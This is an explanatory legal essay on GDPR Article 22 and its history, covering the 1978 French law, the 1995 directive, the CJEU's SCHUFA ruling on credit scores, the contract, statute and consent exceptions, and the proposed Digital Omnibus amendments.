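# Rights Against Solely Automated Decisions and the Legal Protection of Human Judgment

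## What a right to a human decision is and where it came from

A right to a human decision is a legal limit on how far an organisation may leave decisions about people to software alone. The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Related provisions appear in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires that people can supervise certain AI systems, and in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 United Nations treaty that guarantees citizens a part in public affairs.

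Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software turns her income, debts and payment history into a score, compares it with a threshold and sends her a refusal within seconds, without anyone at the bank reading her application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives a refusal by a scoring model as a typical case, and the GDPR's preamble mentions the "automatic refusal of an online credit application". Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed and so bears the duties. The woman is the data subject, the person the data are about. The refusal is a solely automated decision because software reached it with no meaningful human involvement before it took effect.

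A person could be involved in this case in three ways. If a loan officer with the authority, information and time to change the outcome had weighed the case before the refusal went out, that would have been meaningful human involvement, and Article 22 would not apply. If the woman complains and a member of staff re-examines the refusal, the GDPR calls that human intervention. For human oversight, the AI Act requires the makers and users of a high-risk AI system (one in a use that the act lists, such as hiring, credit, benefits or justice) to make sure that people can monitor, override and stop it. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system. One of these roles can exist without the others. For example, an engineer who can switch off the scoring software at any moment may never see this woman's file, and the clerk who reopens her file may have no say over the threshold.

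### France, 1974 to 1978

The rule began in France. Early in 1974 a government project called SAFARI, which would have used a single identifier for each person across all public files, provoked an outcry in the press. The prime minister forbade new links between files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had already harmed anyone's liberty. It was more alarmed by the claim that computers make no mistakes. It wrote that a computer can catch contradictions in its data but cannot be surprised by a conclusion that is slanted or morally wrong. Its results still carry authority, and the people who ordered them usually have an interest in invoking that authority.

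The commission accepted the use of computers to help prepare a decision, provided that a person then exercised real judgement before deciding. It considered relying on them entirely to appraise human situations a *démission*, an abdication. It made an exception for decisions that have to be automatic, and it regarded payroll systems, which apply precise rules to objective data, as harmless.

Parliament passed the law in December 1977, and it is dated 6 January 1978. One text before the Sénat, the upper house, criticised the government's bill for aiming less to protect liberties than to give automated processing an institutional footing. Article 2, as it stands in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), forbids courts to base a decision that appraises human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Public authorities and private bodies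 may not use such a profile as the *only* basis for such a decision, so an employer could use one if something else counted too. Article 3 added a right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against you.

Few countries followed France. Bygrave (2000) writes in *Minding the machine* that fewer than a handful had such a rule before 1995. Besides France, he names Portugal, which passed its law in 1991, and Spain, which did so in 1992.

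### The European Commission's reasons

In 1990 the European Commission, the body that drafts European legislation, proposed a data protection directive with a clause similar to the French one. Bygrave, a legal scholar then at the Norwegian Research Centre for Computers and Law, compares the Commission's explanation of that draft with its explanation of the amended 1992 draft. The two explanations are about different people.

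In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect a person's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to him. Powerful institutions were building extensive profiles of individuals, and a person they judged only by his "data shadow" would lose any capacity to influence them. In 1992 the Commission turned to the human decision-maker. It wrote that the output of ever more sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". The French report had described the same problem as *démission*. Psychologists now call the underlying tendency automation bias, in which people follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

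In the loan example, the 1990 reason concerns the applicant and the 1992 reason concerns the loan officer. If the bank does employ an officer but he signs whatever the software recommends, he has stopped judging, in approvals as much as in refusals. An applicant with a high score gets her loan and has no reason to complain. If only applicants can exercise the right, his lapse will rarely come to light unless a refused applicant objects.

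The 1992 draft fitted the first reason better than the second, because it covered only decisions that went against the person. The Commission illustrated this with credit. A lender could approve loans on an automatic assessment alone, but after a negative score it should, for example, hold back its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The Commission also condemned employers who reject job-seekers solely on the results of a computerised psychological test. Both examples protect the person judged, but neither addresses the habits of an official whose software mostly gives favourable answers.

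Bygrave finds a further concern beneath both explanations, that a person's data image displaces the person and threatens human dignity. He argues that being judged by a machine may in some circumstances be insulting enough to count as a significant effect in law. German-trained lawyers and others still defend the rule on grounds of dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

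Better software would address some of these reasons more than others. Greater accuracy does not address concerns about dignity or participation, because even a correct refusal comes from a process in which the applicant had no voice. It only partly addresses the worry about abdication. An official gives a result too much weight only if he trusts it more than it deserves, so fewer errors mean less harm in each case, but they also give him better grounds for deferring and less practice in disagreeing. Someone who cares only about correct outcomes will conclude that where the software errs less often than the official, his involvement harms applicants. The Commission's two explanations do not answer that objection, since they rest on the view that responsibility and participation have value apart from the error rate.

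### From Article 15 to Article 22

Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) brought the rule into European law. Every person was to have the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. The legislators dropped the draft's explicit limit to adverse decisions, but Bygrave doubts that the final text covers purely beneficial ones.

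States implement a directive through their own laws, and they interpreted this one in two ways. Bygrave reports that Belgium prohibited solely automated decisions, while Norway gave people a right to object, so the software's decision stands unless somebody objects. On his reading, even a successful objection under Article 15 only obliges the controller to review the criteria critically, and it may then keep them unchanged.

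During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to allow solely automated decisions if the person consented to them. The Commission refused in 1992 because it considered neither consent nor the hope of a contract a sufficient safeguard where the two sides are not on equal terms, such as when someone is looking for a job. Article 15 therefore had exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a statute authorises, but none for consent.

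Bygrave admired the principle but had little faith in the provision. The right applied only when several conditions were all met, and he compared it to a house of cards that the data practices of the day could easily topple. In 2000, he thought fully automated decisions of the relevant type were still far from widespread, but he expected that to change.

The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 kept the core of Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, but the GDPR binds organisations directly, without national laws in between. Article 22 also names profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and adds explicit consent as a third exception, which the Commission had rejected in 1992. The remedy is stronger too. Article 15 gave, as an example of a safeguard, arrangements for the person to put his point of view.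 Article 22(3) guarantees at least a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision when the controller relies on contract or consent.

Scholars have since offered further reasons for the rule. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, trace the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions to constitutional values. Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, stresses people's interest in understanding themselves and their surroundings, which he calls cognitive sovereignty. He thinks these provisions have considerable potential to protect it but are too narrow and ambiguous to do so by themselves.

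### What each instrument protects

Article 22 protects individuals against solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It binds controllers, whether they are ministries or banks. The data subject can invoke it against the controller, complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. According to Rijo, the group of EU data protection authorities that issued guidelines on the article in 2017 read it as a prohibition, so a controller must comply even if nobody objects. A recent proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a European digital rights network, objected to it in March 2026. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but since February 2026 its law has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with stricter limits where sensitive data such as health records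 are involved.

The AI Act regulates the AI system itself. Its human oversight rules aim to prevent or reduce the risks that high-risk AI poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, the company that develops a system, must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The deployer must then assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Of the three instruments, the act comes closest to the worry of 1992, because it mentions automation bias by name. Public authorities do most of the enforcement. An affected person may complain to them, and in many cases may ask the deployer to explain what part the system played in a decision, but the act does not give her a right to have a person decide her case afresh.

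ICCPR Article 25 gives every citizen the right to share in running public affairs, either in person or through representatives they have freely chosen, to vote and stand in genuine elections, and to have access to public service on equal terms. It binds the states that have joined the treaty and places no direct duty on a bank or a software company. A citizen can rely on it in national courts where domestic law allows, and can afterwards complain to the UN Human Rights Committee if the state has accepted that procedure. The article does not mention software, and it would not help the refused loan applicant, because a private lender's credit decision is not the conduct of public affairs.

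### Being judged by a person and holding the power to judge

Collective human control is people's ability to steer and correct how their society is governed through institutions that people run. A society could give everyone a human decision and still lack this control. For example, every lender in a country might employ officers who read each file carefully but all apply criteria from a single model whose design no regulator, court or parliament can examine or change. A person would decide each application, but the public would have no control over what counts as a good borrower.

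In the opposite arrangement, people keep the power to judge while software does most of the judging. Bygrave describes Norway's housing aid scheme, where computers did much but not all of the work of assessing benefits. A household may receive an answer that no official has considered, but the criteria are public rules that elected politicians can rewrite if the results are bad.

The French commission of 1975 observed that some uses of computers weigh on people's lives without processing any data about named individuals. It imagined the inhabitants of a valley that computers had picked as the best site for a dangerous factory, and employees whose pay rises a national plan had capped using a model they did not understand, and asked whether such people would feel entirely free. It also warned of a "substitution de pouvoir", a shift of power to the specialists who build the models, because the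 official in charge usually cannot analyse the model and has only common sense to set against an impressive scientific apparatus. The commission considered this shift an abuse of power if the specialists had secretly shaped the model to favour one course.

An individual right does little to protect the valley's inhabitants. The software has not made a decision about any one of them or profiled anyone, so neither Article 2 of the French law nor Article 22 would apply. Some researchers argue that people could gradually lose control of their institutions in this way, with no single decision that anyone could challenge. For such uses, the commission instead proposed requiring model builders to disclose their data and reasoning. Officials who relied on a model for decisions affecting liberties would have to declare it and answer questions from experts appointed by a supervisory body.

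Besides the individual right, the 1978 law created an independent commission of seventeen members, four of them sitting parliamentarians. The state had to obtain a reasoned opinion from the commission before setting up most automated files on named people. The government could override an unfavourable opinion only with the assent of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Article 22, however, descends from the law's clause on profiles, which dealt with one person and one decision at a time.

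## Deciding whether a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives the data subject a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing", profiling included, if that decision has legal effects "concerning him or her" or affects the person "similarly significantly". The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, software reached it alone, and its effect on the person is legal or comparably serious. If any of these conditions is not met, the rest of the GDPR still governs the organisation's handling of personal data.

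The regulation defines profiling but not "decision", "solely" or "similarly significantly". Recital 71, the part of the preamble that explains the article, gives the examples of a refused credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, gave fuller advice in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which lawyers cite as WP251. It revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them that May.

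In its work programme for 2026 and 2027, the EDPB (2026) plans to update the group's old guidelines on fines and on data protection officers, but does not list those on automated decisions. It is also preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which, like the existing guidelines, will not bind courts. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *A view from Brussels* that the joint guidelines could be final by the end of 2026.

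### A decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted "decision" more widely than its everyday meaning of a final yes or no in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. Citing Recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure", it concluded that the word covers many kinds of act that can affect a person, including the calculation of a number.

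An early step in a longer process can also count as a solely automated decision. The Article 29 Working Party describes an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and uses software to sift out the irrelevant ones. People later choose among the remaining candidates, but applicants whom the software drops go no further. The Working Party treats the sifting as automated decision-making that needs one of the article's exceptions.

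A decision can be solely automated without involving profiling. An authority that issues speeding fines purely on camera evidence makes automated decisions without evaluating anyone's character or habits. If it tracked a driver's record over time and set the fine accordingly, it would be profiling as well. Profiling can also occur without a decision. A data broker that sorts people into marketing segments profiles them, but whether it also makes decisions about them depends on the circumstances.

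### Based solely on automated processing

The Working Party explains the second condition with two online loan applications. In one, a person decides whether to lend based on a software-generated profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the system delivers the answer without any prior, meaningful assessment by a person. Only the second decision is solely automated. A lender may thus automate almost everything before the decision, provided that a person really makes it.

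To keep a decision from being solely automated, a person has to be involved before it takes effect, because human intervention afterwards doesn't make it any less automated. It also isn't enough that someone at a bank chose the model and set the threshold. People design all software, so if that work counted, no decision would ever be solely automated.

The Article 29 Working Party anticipated that controllers might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system produces. It considers a decision solely automated if the employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, the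 written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Telling a real review from a token one is harder in practice, because the file shows the same signature in both cases.

### Legal or similarly significant effects

A legal effect changes somebody's rights or legal status. The Working Party's examples include cancelling a contract, refusing entry to a country and denying citizenship. It also lists both entitlement to a social benefit and denial of one, so a favourable decision can count on the regulators' reading. Bygrave had doubted that the 1995 directive covered favourable decisions.

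The alternative, an effect that is "similarly" significant, is vaguer. The directive had only "significantly", and the Working Party infers from the added word that the effect must be about as serious as a legal one. It has in mind decisions that could greatly change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, affect them for a long time or, in extreme cases, exclude or discriminate against them. Decisions on credit, health services, jobs and university places can all qualify. The Working Party admits that the threshold is hard to define precisely.

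Whether an online advert has a significant effect can depend on who sees it. An advert for a mainstream fashion shop, aimed at women in Brussels aged between 25 and 35, would normally fall below the threshold. The same technique could significantly affect someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans, because he may take one and sink further into debt. The Working Party also considers how intrusively the advertiser tracks people across websites and devices, and what those people expect. This creates a difficulty for careful advertisers, who may have to profile people more closely to learn whether their adverts reach vulnerable people.

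Other people's behaviour can also produce the effect. In a hypothetical case from the guidelines, a credit card company cuts a customer's limit based on the behaviour of people who live in her area and shop at the same stores, without considering her own repayment record. The decision is still about her, and it affects her finances.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA Holding AG is a private German company that supplies lenders with information on consumers' creditworthiness. It calculates a score, the probability that a person will do something such as repay a loan, by placing her in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

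A lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

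OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU in October 2021 whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article.

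The GDPR entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Wiesbaden judges had noticed that if the lender alone made the decision, OQ could not claim this information from SCHUFA, and the lender might owe it to her but would not have it. In 2017 the Working Party had assumed that a lender relying on an agency's score must be able to explain it, but the Court accepted that lenders generally cannot.

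On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit. It considered three conditions. First, the concept of a decision is broad enough to include a probability value. Second, scoring is a form of profiling, and SCHUFA did it automatically. Third, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is poor, so the score affected the applicant at least significantly. If the law treated the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision, companies could get round the article by dividing the work between them.

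The Court thus looked for automation at the agency and for the effect at the lender. It did not need to know whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's application, and a clerk there who approves every recommendation does not help SCHUFA's case. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The Working Party had allowed for this in 2017, when it noted that a data broker may itself come under the article if other companies use its profiles.

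A score's legal status therefore depends on how the lender uses it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain figure, while another buys the same scores, talks to the applicants and refuses 55. The agency that sold the scores has probably made automated decisions about the first bank's applicants, but may have made none about the second's. The judgment gives no percentage at which a lender begins to draw "strongly" on a score, and an agency may not know how its clients use its scores, so the cautious course is to assume that Article 22 covers every score it sells.

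The reasoning extends beyond credit. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, observes that the judgment also covers service providers that generate scores or probability values for others. A company that sells employers ratings of job applicants would be in SCHUFA's position if the employers interviewed almost nobody rated below a certain score.

For OQ, the ruling meant that the GDPR prohibited the scoring unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law supplied one, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. Rijo reports that in February 2025, in a later case that also involved trade secrets, the Court required controllers to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A controller that claims trade secrecy must submit the claim to the competent authority or court and cannot simply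 refuse to answer.

### A prohibition or a right to object

The word "right" in Article 22(1) suggests something that a person has to exercise, which is how Norway read the 1995 directive. When the Working Party invited comments on its draft, a privacy think tank with business members argued for the same reading of the GDPR in *Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2017). The GDPR's text gives this reading some support, since Article 22 is in the chapter on the rights of the data subject and Article 12(2) refers to the exercise of rights under Articles 15 to 22.

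The GDPR chapter that includes Article 22 also contains duties that controllers must fulfil without being asked, such as the duty to inform people under Articles 13 and 14. The heading of Article 22's section lists the right to object and automated decisions separately. Article 21 requires controllers to draw people's attention to the right to object, but Article 22 has no equally explicit duty.

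Two further arguments against reading Article 22 as a right to object concern its exceptions. The Working Party thought that an exception for explicit consent would make little sense on that reading, since nobody can both consent and object to the same processing. This is not decisive, because the exception could mean that a person who has consented cannot object afterwards. The second argument is stronger. If Article 22(1) were a right to object, an objection would oblige the controller to bring in a person. But where the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) already entitles the data subject to human intervention on request, so those two exceptions would take almost nothing away from her.

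In SCHUFA, the CJEU held with little argument that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which can be infringed even if the person affected does not invoke it. The Court read Article 22(1) together with Article 22(2) and Recital 71, which allow solely automated decisions only in the cases they list.

Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 online applications in a year and 50 of the applicants object. If Article 22(1) were a right to object, a person would decide those 50 cases and the other 9,950 refusals would stand. Under a prohibition, a bank that cannot rely on contract, statute or consent has broken the law 10,000 times, and the regulator can act before anyone complains. If the bank can rely on contract or consent, the two readings differ little, because it may refuse all 10,000 automatically and must provide a person for the applicants who ask.

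The prohibition therefore matters most for controllers with no exception to rely on, and the Working Party told them not to go ahead. The prohibition also protects people who do not know that they were subject to an automated decision, and people who have no reason to object because the decision was favourable. OQ had asked SCHUFA for information and erasure but had not objected to an automated decision. On the older reading, SCHUFA could have argued that Article 22 did not yet apply.

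The prohibition may not last. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would turn it into a permission with conditions. EDRi warned that automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, want the wording to keep the prohibition as the Court clarified it. EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise text among the member states left the change out. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, and the Court's reading stands until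 the amendments become law.

### What Article 22 does not reach

Software that ranks posts or videos profiles each user and runs without human involvement, but it usually falls outside Article 22 because any single placement has little effect. A feed's influence builds up over thousands of small choices, while Article 22 applies to one decision at a time. The Article 29 Working Party recognised that profiling can lock people into a category and narrow their choice of books, music or news, but it listed this among the general risks of profiling. Its advice on significant effects deals with adverts and prices instead. The EDPB is still finalising guidelines on how the GDPR relates to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has its own rules on recommender systems.

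A decision does not meet the second condition if a person really weighs the automated advice before making it. In the Working Party's example, an automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before deciding. Since SCHUFA, an organisation that buys such advice from outside also has to check how often it follows it, because a recommendation that it follows almost every time may itself count as the decision.

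A policy that affects a group does not concern a particular "him or her" when it is adopted. If a city uses a model to redraw its school catchment areas, the new map may matter more to some families than any loan, but it is not a decision about an identified child. If software then applies the map and refuses a named child a place, that refusal is such a decision, and the family can invoke Article 22 against it. The article gives them no way to challenge the map itself.

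Organisations have no rights under Article 22, because the GDPR protects natural persons. Software may refuse credit to a limited company without human involvement, even if the refusal ruins the company. A sole trader is a natural person, so Article 22 could apply if she were refused in the same way. It may also protect a company's owner if the lender scores her personally before lending to the company.

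Systems that use no personal data are outside the GDPR. A flood-control system that opens a sluice when the river reaches a certain height may ruin a farmer's crop without any human involvement, but it processes only water levels. This limit depends on how broadly the law defines personal data, and the Omnibus put that definition in question too. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the current definition.

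### Five cases

The woman whose bank refused her loan within seconds has the simplest case. The refusal is a decision about her, no person considered it first, and both Recital 71 and the Working Party treat refusing credit as a significant effect. The bank has broken the law unless it can rely on an exception. If the bank bought her credit score from an agency and refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, the agency has also made a decision about her, and she can ask both of them to explain the logic behind their decisions.

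If a loan officer reads an applicant's payslips, asks about a missed payment from two years ago and sometimes lends to people with poor scores, the bank's decision is not solely automated. Because he does not draw strongly on the credit agency's score, the agency's calculation is probably not a decision either. If he instead refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the bank may still be able to show that he considered each file, but the agency's situation is close to the facts of SCHUFA. If the bank calculates the score itself, the gap in legal protection that troubled the Court does not arise, because the bank has both the formula and the duty to explain it. The case then depends on whether the officer had any real influence.

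A news feed easily meets the second condition. Placing one post above another may count as a decision under the Court's broad definition, though this is open to argument. The feed normally fails the third condition, since moving a post down the page has little effect on anyone's position. A feed that withheld job adverts from some users would come closer to meeting it, because the Working Party counts decisions that put people at a serious disadvantage in finding work. A feed for children might also come closer. Recital 71 rules out solely automated decisions about children, but the article itself does not repeat this. The Working Party stops short of an absolute ban, but accepts that software that influences a child's choices and behaviour could have a significant effect.

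When a bank lets a model choose which branches to close, the choice affects thousands of customers, and an elderly man without a car may lose his only practical way of getting cash. But the closure is not a decision about him, because the model compares rents, staff costs and transaction totals to produce a list of buildings. This is true even if the totals come from customers' accounts, so that the GDPR governs how the bank handles that data. If the software also selects which employees will lose their jobs, however, it makes a decision about each one, with legal effects, and Article 22 applies.

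Finally, suppose a minister adopts a housing benefit policy that an AI system drafted. Article 22 does not apply, whether or not she read the draft, because the policy does not single out any data subject. A person made the decision if she read the draft critically and changed parts of it, while the Working Party's warning about token involvement might suggest that the decision was solely automated if she signed it unread. Once the ministry's software uses the policy to cut the benefits of named tenants, each cut is a decision that Article 22 covers.

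## Checking whether contract, statute or consent removes the protection

Article 22(2) of the GDPR lifts the prohibition on solely automated decisions if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

In these cases a decision can take effect without anyone considering the matter first, but some protections remain. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Agreeing to an automated decision therefore waives only part of the protection. The woman who applied for a loan online has to wait until the bank refuses her application before she can insist that someone read it.

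### The contract exception

Under the Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines, the controller must show that a *solely automated* decision is necessary for the contract, and it fails if another effective method would intrude less on the person. A bank therefore can't meet the test merely by showing that it has to decide whether to lend before it makes a loan.

The Working Party accepted that the number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. In its example, an employer with tens of thousands of applicants might therefore need software to draw up the shortlist. An employer with eighty applicants could hardly make the same argument, since a manager can read eighty CVs in a day or two.

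In July 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted the same word in Article 6 of the GDPR, which lets companies process personal data when this is necessary for a contract. Meta had relied on that provision to combine data about its users from different services and websites. The Court required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the service and to have no workable, less intrusive alternative. It was not enough that the contract mentioned the processing or that Meta found it useful.

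If courts apply that standard to Article 22, a wish to save on salaries will not satisfy it. Mortgage lenders would find the exception hard to use, because their staff decided applications by hand for decades and customers expect to wait. A shop that offers credit at the till has a better case, since its customers want an answer while they are standing there. Much depends on how a court describes the contract. A loan does not need an instant decision unless it is described as an "instant loan", and the lender chooses how to advertise it. A court that accepted the lender's description without question would let the lender decide whether the exception applies.

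A credit agency such as SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores. But the exception refers to a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", and the lender is also a data controller, so the agency could argue that the lender's contract is enough. It would still have to show that the lender needed a score that almost entirely determines the lender's decision.

### The statutory exception

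A statute can authorise the decision regardless of the person's wishes. The statute must apply to the controller and must itself contain suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives preventing fraud and tax evasion as examples of purposes such a law may serve.

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has an exception of this kind for insurers. Software may decide a claim alone if it grants the customer's request. It may also apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but if the insurer does not then pay in full, the customer can have a person review the claim. This exception separates favourable from adverse decisions, much as the European Commission proposed in 1992 to do for all automated decisions.

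Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by statute, but the Court of Justice closed much of this gap in SCHUFA. It read Article 22 with Recital 71 and held that the safeguards in such a statute must include human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest the decision, as well as measures against errors and discrimination. It also held that national legislators cannot use the statutory exception to authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles. A statute that merely allows a company to "use automated means" would probably not meet these requirements.

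### Consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Article 22 also requires it to be explicit. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent describe explicit consent as an express statement, such as a signed declaration or an online form in which the person confirms in words that she agrees. Someone who clicks "apply now" on a bank's website shows that she wants a loan, but not that she accepts a decision by software. The bank also cannot hide her agreement in its general terms, because Article 7 requires it to present a request for consent separately and in plain language.

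She can withdraw her consent at any time, and the bank must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. If she withdraws while her application is pending, a person must decide it unless another exception applies. If she withdraws after the refusal, the refusal remains lawful and she has to contest it under Article 22(3).

The requirement that consent be free is harder to meet. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is not free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment, and a clear imbalance between the two sides counts against it, particularly where the controller is a public authority. The EDPB applies the same reasoning to work, where it considers employees and job-seekers unlikely to consent freely in most cases because they may fear the consequences of saying no. An applicant who declines an automated test, for example, cannot know whether the employer will drop her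 for it. The Commission gave this reason in 1992 for refusing a consent exception. The GDPR allows the exception but in effect addresses the objection through its definition of consent.

A bank's power over its customers is less obvious, but Article 7(4) also makes it harder for the bank to rely on consent. In judging whether consent is free, courts must take the utmost account of whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that is not necessary for the contract. If the loan contract requires a solely automated decision, the bank can rely on the contract exception and does not need consent. If it does not, and the bank refuses to lend without consent, the consent is probably invalid.

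Consent is therefore most useful to a bank that offers a real alternative, such as an officer who will consider the same application on the same terms. An alternative can be more or less real. Software may answer in ten seconds and the officer in ten days, partly because reading takes time and partly because the bank employs too few officers. In its Meta judgment, the Court accepted that a company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent service without the unwanted processing. A bank could cite that passage to justify charging for human consideration, and the customers least able to pay would then consent to the software because they could not afford the officer.

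There is still a case for letting people consent. Someone whom loan officers have treated with prejudice may trust a scoring model more, and a rule that overrides her preference treats her as unable to judge her own interests. But her choice also affects other customers. If nine in ten choose the software, the bank will keep fewer officers, and the remaining customers will wait longer for one. Philosophers who argue that people cannot give some rights away are often concerned about such effects on others.

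### Sensitive data

Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for special categories of data, which include data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented or if a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The controller must also have suitable safeguards in place.

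A contract alone is therefore not enough. A life insurer that wants software to set premiums from medical records must obtain explicit consent or rely on a law that serves a substantial public interest, even if the policy requires the calculation. The GDPR also allows the EU and its member states to provide that consent cannot lift the ban on processing sensitive data. The insurer would then have only the public-interest route.

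In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, for example when a spouse's name discloses someone's sexual orientation. The current-account transactions that a bank's scoring model reads will include payments to pharmacies, churches and trade unions. If the model uses those payments, the bank may need explicit consent for a decision that it thought the contract covered.

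### What remains after contract or consent

The safeguards in Article 22(3) are a minimum. An applicant who is refused can ask the bank to have a person re-examine the decision. The bank must respond free of charge and normally within a month, though it can take two more months if the request is complex. The Working Party expects this reviewer to meet the same standard as one who acts before the decision, and to consider anything the applicant adds, such as an explanation that a missed payment on her record came from a bank error she has since corrected.

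To contest a decision effectively, she needs to know how the software reached it. The Court of Justice ruled on that point in February 2025, and Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling that May, ordering a credit agency to supply compliant information within four weeks. The Digital Omnibus would also make it easier for controllers to refuse requests for such information that they consider abusive.

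The safeguards have limits. A request for review does not suspend the decision, so an applicant may win the review after the job or flat has gone to someone else. The reviewer may also confirm the refusal. A bank has to review a decision only when someone asks, so its workload depends on how many people know of the right and think it worth using.

Article 22(3) contains no exception that would let the applicant sign these safeguards away too. It requires the controller to provide them when the automated decision is based on her consent or a contract. A term in the loan agreement excluding human intervention would contradict the condition on which the law allows that decision, although she can choose not to request intervention.

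### The Digital Omnibus and the word "necessary"

In its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to change Article 22. Its version replaced the opening statement of the data subject's right with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects could be solely automated "only where" contract, statute or consent allowed it. The Commission also specified that the contract exception would apply whether or not the controller could have reached the decision in another way.

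Many critics focused on the loss of the prohibition. AK Europa, in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Read literally, however, "only where" forbids the same decisions as before, and does not suggest that anyone has to object first. The new wording is risky because courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a controller could argue that the conditions of a permission need not be read as strictly. The addition to the contract exception would have had a more direct effect, because it changed which decisions qualify.

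In their joint opinion of 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked to keep the prohibition. The governments' first compromise already left out the Commission's rewording. By April, the Cypriot presidency of the Council had prepared a second compromise. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that the text preserves "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" because several delegations demanded it.

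The Council of the EU's version of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and repeats the safeguards and the rule on sensitive data. But the Council kept the Commission's idea about contracts in Recital 38, under which the fact that a person could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller" from leaving it to software. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the controller should use the less intrusive one.

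Suppose a bank receives 300 loan applications a month and employs three officers who have time to read them. On the Working Party's reading, the bank would have trouble showing that it needs a solely automated decision, because its staff are an effective alternative. Under Recital 38, having those officers would not prevent the bank from automating. It would instead have to compare models with each other, and might have to choose one that uses only repayment history over an equally accurate one that analyses every transaction.

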